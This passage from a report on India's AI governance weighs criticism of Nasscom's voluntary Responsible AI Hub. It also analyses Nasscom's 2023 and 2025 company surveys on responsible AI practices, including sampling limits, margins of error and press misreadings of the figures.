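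The critics mostly write about India's national policy, but several of their arguments also apply to the hub. The Law School Policy Review (2026) argues that voluntary rules work where companies have a habit of compliance and public bodies can monitor them, and that India has struggled with both. This is a serious problem for the hub because it cannot penalise anyone. Nasscom's members may value their reputations, but little-known companies have less reputation to protect.

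*What it will take for India's new AI governance guidelines to work*, published by Tech Policy Press, raises a second worry, that dominant firms may bend standards to their advantage while careful companies bear the cost of compliance. The article calls for independent audits with clear rules. The hub's record lends some support to this concern. The 2022 risk tool measures harm mostly by its cost to the company, a flaw that outside reviewers might have caught. The wider group behind the playbook is an improvement, but the people with the most to lose from a bad system are still largely absent.

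Tech Policy Press' *India's AI governance guidelines report a medley of approaches* criticises the earlier draft of the national guidelines for relying on voluntary commitments, which it says create no effective duties towards citizens. If a bank's AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person cannot enforce the playbook against the bank and would have to rely on some other law. In *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices*, Amnesty International (2026) criticises "soft governance instruments" through which industry and government deepen their alliances, and calls for binding prohibitions on technologies incompatible with human rights.

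The two sides are closest on low-risk uses. In *Making AI Self-Regulation Work* (2025), Mohanty reports that government, industry and civil society generally agree that self-regulation is needed but disagree on whether it is enough for high-risk applications. Nasscom's own 2022 proposal allows for targeted rules on those applications. The critics have the better argument on high-risk uses, because a mistake in hiring, lending or medicine can do lasting damage before a company's reputation suffers. The playbook does little to settle this dispute, since its risk lists are the same for every sector and a hospital would start from the same steps as an online shop.

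## What do Nasscom's surveys show about responsible AI in Indian companies?

Between 2023 and 2025, the share of surveyed companies taking formal steps on responsible AI rose by about half. The share calling their own practices mature stayed at about 30% overall but fell among startups and small and medium companies. The figures are executives' assessments of their own companies, and they cannot show whether the hub contributed to the change.

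### How Nasscom ran the surveys

In October and November 2023, Nasscom ran what it calls a "dipstick survey", or quick check, of 535 senior executives at companies that develop or use AI commercially in India. It recruited them through a public call online and in person at its events. Executives recruited this way are probably more interested in responsible AI than most, so the results are likely to overstate the progress of Indian companies in general.

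Each executive chose one of four descriptions for their company:

- Matured: it has mature responsible AI practices and policies.
- Advancing: it has begun formal steps towards adopting them.
- Exploring: it has a basic awareness of the subject but no formal strategy or framework.
- Lagging: it has no responsible AI practices.

The executives chose their label before answering nine questions based on the Resource Kit and the generative AI guidelines, so the label is an opinion, not a score calculated from their answers. Two companies with the same practices could easily choose different labels. Of the 156 companies that called themselves mature, only 55% said they had an AI ethics board or committee. A company can manage AI well without one, but the "mature" companies clearly have quite different arrangements.

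Nasscom sorted the companies by annual revenue, so a "startup" in the survey could be an old company with modest sales. Startups had less than 1 billion rupees, small and medium companies had 1 to 2.5 billion, and large companies had more.

Nasscom surveyed 574 executives in the same two months of 2025 and released the results at RICON in January 2026. The 2025 results below come from press reports, the fullest of which is The Tribune's *30% Indian businesses have responsible AI practices*. The reports give percentages by company size and sector, but not the number of companies in each group, how Nasscom recruited them, or whether any of them had taken part in 2023.

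### What changed in two years

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executives surveyed | 535 | 574 |
| **All companies** | | |
| Mature | 29% | about 30% |
| Taking formal steps | about 30% | 45% |
| Basic awareness or no practices | about 40% | about 25% |
| **Mature, by size** | | |
| Large | 43% | 46% |
| Small and medium | 28% | 20% |
| Startups | 19% | 16% |
| **Mature, by sector** | | |
| Banking, finance and insurance | 38% | 35% |
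| Technology, media and telecoms | 30% | 31% |
| Healthcare | 21% | 18% |

The 25% in the third row of results is what remains after subtracting the other two groups from 100%.

Several news outlets reported these results as uniform progress. Lokmat Times wrote of a "clear year-on-year improvement since 2023", and CIO&Leader's *Indian Companies Race Ahead in Responsible AI* described a "marked improvement". The Free Press Journal's *60% Of Indian Firms Confident In Scaling AI Have Mature Frameworks* described startups and smaller companies as "gaining ground" in a sentence about maturity, although the share of mature companies fell in both groups.

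The claim holds for formal steps. With two random samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about six percentage points, and the rise was about 15. A different mix of company types could not explain it either, because in 2023 the share taking formal steps was 35% among large companies, 30% among startups and 25% among small and medium ones, and no combination of those groups could have reached 45%. Unless Nasscom recruited respondents very differently in 2025, a larger share of the companies it reaches have probably taken formal steps.

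The claim does not hold for maturity. The overall figure depends on how many large companies take part, because they report mature practices far more often than the rest. One way to remove that effect is to apply the 2025 rates to the 2023 mix of 206 large companies, 64 small and medium ones and 265 startups:

(206 × 0.46) + (64 × 0.20) + (265 × 0.16) ≈ 150 mature companies

150 ÷ 535 ≈ 28%

The 2023 figure was 29%, so with the mix held constant there is no improvement, and the one-point fall is too small to count as a decline. The same rates suggest that large companies made up more of the 2025 sample. If smaller companies and startups took part in the same proportions as before, large companies must have grown from 39% of the sample in 2023 to about 45% in 2025 to produce an overall rate of 30%.

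This calculation also does not account for any change in the mix of companies that develop AI and companies that use it. In 2023, 34% of companies that only developed AI called themselves mature, compared with 39% of those that both developed and used it and 18% of those that only used it. A larger share of developers in the survey would therefore raise the overall figure even if no company had changed. The press reports do not give this breakdown for 2025.

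### How much of this could be chance?

The fall among small and medium companies, from 28% to 20%, looks like the most worrying result in the table. But it rests on very few companies. In 2023 there were only 64 of them, of which about 18 called themselves mature. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 64) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points

The true share in 2023 could therefore have been from about 17% to 39%, a range that includes the 2025 figure of 20%. The 2025 figure also has a margin of error, which nobody can calculate without knowing the number of companies.

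The three-point changes among large companies and startups are also within the margin of error. The healthcare figure is even less reliable. Nasscom surveyed 42 healthcare companies in 2023, so the 21% represents nine companies, and one more or one fewer would have moved it by over two points. These margins also understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated for random samples and Nasscom's respondents were volunteers.

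Nasscom surveyed only companies that already work with AI, so its figure of 35% of financial firms with mature practices doesn't describe Indian finance as a whole. A Reserve Bank of India committee found that fewer than a quarter of the financial firms it surveyed were using AI, mostly the bigger banks and non-bank lenders, according to Mondaq's *RBI releases report on responsible and ethical enablement of AI*. If 35% of the firms using AI had mature practices, they would make up less than 9% of all financial firms. This is only a rough estimate, because the two surveys covered different firms.

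It is unclear why maturity stood still while more companies took formal steps. Companies that had begun formal work in 2023 had two years to finish it. Some may have finished and then rated themselves lower because generative AI and AI agents created new problems to manage. Others may have stalled after writing a policy. Nasscom would need to follow the same companies over time to find out.

### What the 60% figure means

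Nasscom's 2025 survey found that about 30% of all companies surveyed had mature responsible AI practices. Among companies confident in scaling AI responsibly, the figure was nearly 60%. This higher figure is the survey's most quoted, and it is easily mistaken for the share of all companies.

Analytics India Magazine's *60% AI-ready Firms Mature on Responsible AI, Gaps Persist* correctly gives the 60% as a share of confident companies, but the AI-drafted summary above the article gives it as a share of all Indian firms. CIO&Leader writes in its headline that 60% of companies are "Ready to Scale", which cannot be right if "ready" means confident. If 60% of confident companies are mature, and only 30% of all companies are, then confident companies make up at most about half of the total (0.30 ÷ 0.60).

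Computer Weekly's *India firms warm to responsible AI* also reports a 60% figure, from the 2023 survey. This is the share of all companies that were either mature or taking formal steps, so it can't be compared directly with the 60% figure from 2025. The matching share in 2025 was 75%, a rise of about 15 points.

The link between confidence and maturity is also weaker evidence than it seems. Each executive rated both, and one who thinks well of the company's practices will naturally feel confident about using more AI.

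### Barriers and risks

In both surveys, respondents most often named poor access to high-quality data as their biggest barrier, and the share who did so grew from 33% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. The share naming a shortage of skilled staff fell from 26% to 15%, and the share naming regulatory uncertainty fell from 23% to 20%. In 2023, startups named the skills shortage as their main problem, while larger companies named data. By 2025, regulation was a significant worry for both startups and large companies, and small and medium companies ranked the cost of implementation second.

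The skills figure may have dropped simply because data problems got worse, since executives seem to have named only their biggest barrier. The drop therefore doesn't mean that companies now have enough trained people. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a global survey of about 500 organisations, found a rise instead, with nearly 60% of respondents naming gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier, up from about 50% a year earlier.

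The 2025 survey also covered the risks companies had run into. The most common was hallucinations, false statements that an AI model presents as fact, at 56%. Privacy violations followed at 36%, then a lack of explainability at 35% and unintended bias or discrimination at 29%. The low figure for bias is not very reassuring, because executives could report only the problems they had noticed. An employee can spot an invented court case by looking it up, but a hiring model that marks down one group of applicants may go undetected unless somebody tests for it.

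Executives were most confident about data protection in both years. Monitoring was their weak area in 2025, which matters because many failures appear only after a system is in use. Nearly half of the mature companies, or about one in seven of all those surveyed, thought their existing frameworks could deal with AI agents. The Tribune reports that industry leaders expect most businesses to need to update their frameworks.

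Among mature companies, the share with an ethics board rose from 55% to 65%. In 2023, 69% of executives thought the main responsibility for responsible AI should lie with top management or the board of directors, and in 2025, 48% of companies placed it there. The fall may partly come from a change in the question, because the 2023 figure is about where responsibility should lie and the 2025 figure, as reported, is about where it does.

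### A check from outside

A 2026 survey by ServiceNow, an American business software company, covered 4,500 senior leaders, 350 of them from India. Only 22% of the Indian organisations had processes for testing, auditing and risk assessment, according to IANS's *India’s enterprise AI investment surges 119 pc but governance lags* (2026), but 54% were deploying AI agents, according to The Pioneer's *Only 22% Indian firms have AI governance* (2026).

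The 22% is a little below Nasscom's 30% for mature practices, but far below the 75% that were either mature or taking formal steps. The samples differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is consistent with many companies having a policy or a committee and not yet testing or auditing their systems. ServiceNow also benefits from reporting a gap, because it sells software to companies that want to manage AI better, and Nasscom benefits from reporting that voluntary measures are working.

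### Do companies use the hub's guidance?

Neither of Nasscom's surveys is known to compare companies that use the hub's guidance with companies that don't. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the hub contributed to the rise in formal steps. There is also no baseline from before the launch, because the first survey took place a year after it.

There are many other possible causes. India passed its data protection law in 2023, and MeitY published the national AI guidelines while the second survey was under way. Companies elsewhere were improving too. McKinsey scored organisations, most of which had probably never heard of the hub, on a four-level scale and found that the average rose from 2.0 in 2025 to 2.3 in 2026, with Asia-Pacific ahead of other regions.

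To test the guidance fairly, Nasscom would have to ask companies which guidance they use and then follow users and similar non-users for a few years. It would also have to compare companies that started from about the same level of responsible AI practice, because careful companies are more likely to adopt the guidance.

There is little direct evidence that companies use the guidance. The home page of Nasscom's *Responsible AI Hub* gives no download counts and names no companies that have adopted it. In an interview with INDIAai, the Resource Kit's developers said they hoped to bring its principles and practices to thousands of Indian companies within months, but no published count shows whether they did. The closest to named adopters are NeuroPixel.ai and United We Care, two start-ups scheduled to discuss the playbook at the first RICON, but staff from both had helped review it.

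Citations are easier to find. The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) lists the Resource Kit beside toolkits from Infosys, IBM and Microsoft. The national guidelines adopted that committee's principles. *Responsible AI Policy*, a page from CeRAI, the responsible AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, cites the governance framework and the Architect's Guide. The International Association of Privacy Professionals includes the playbook by Shekhar and Mithal in its online resource centre.

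These citations show that a financial regulator's committee, a university centre and a professional body think the guidance is worth pointing out. The Reserve Bank committee's citation is the most useful of the three because banks have good reason to read what their regulator publishes. But the committee's one sentence on the kit describes what the kit offers and doesn't name any bank that has used it.
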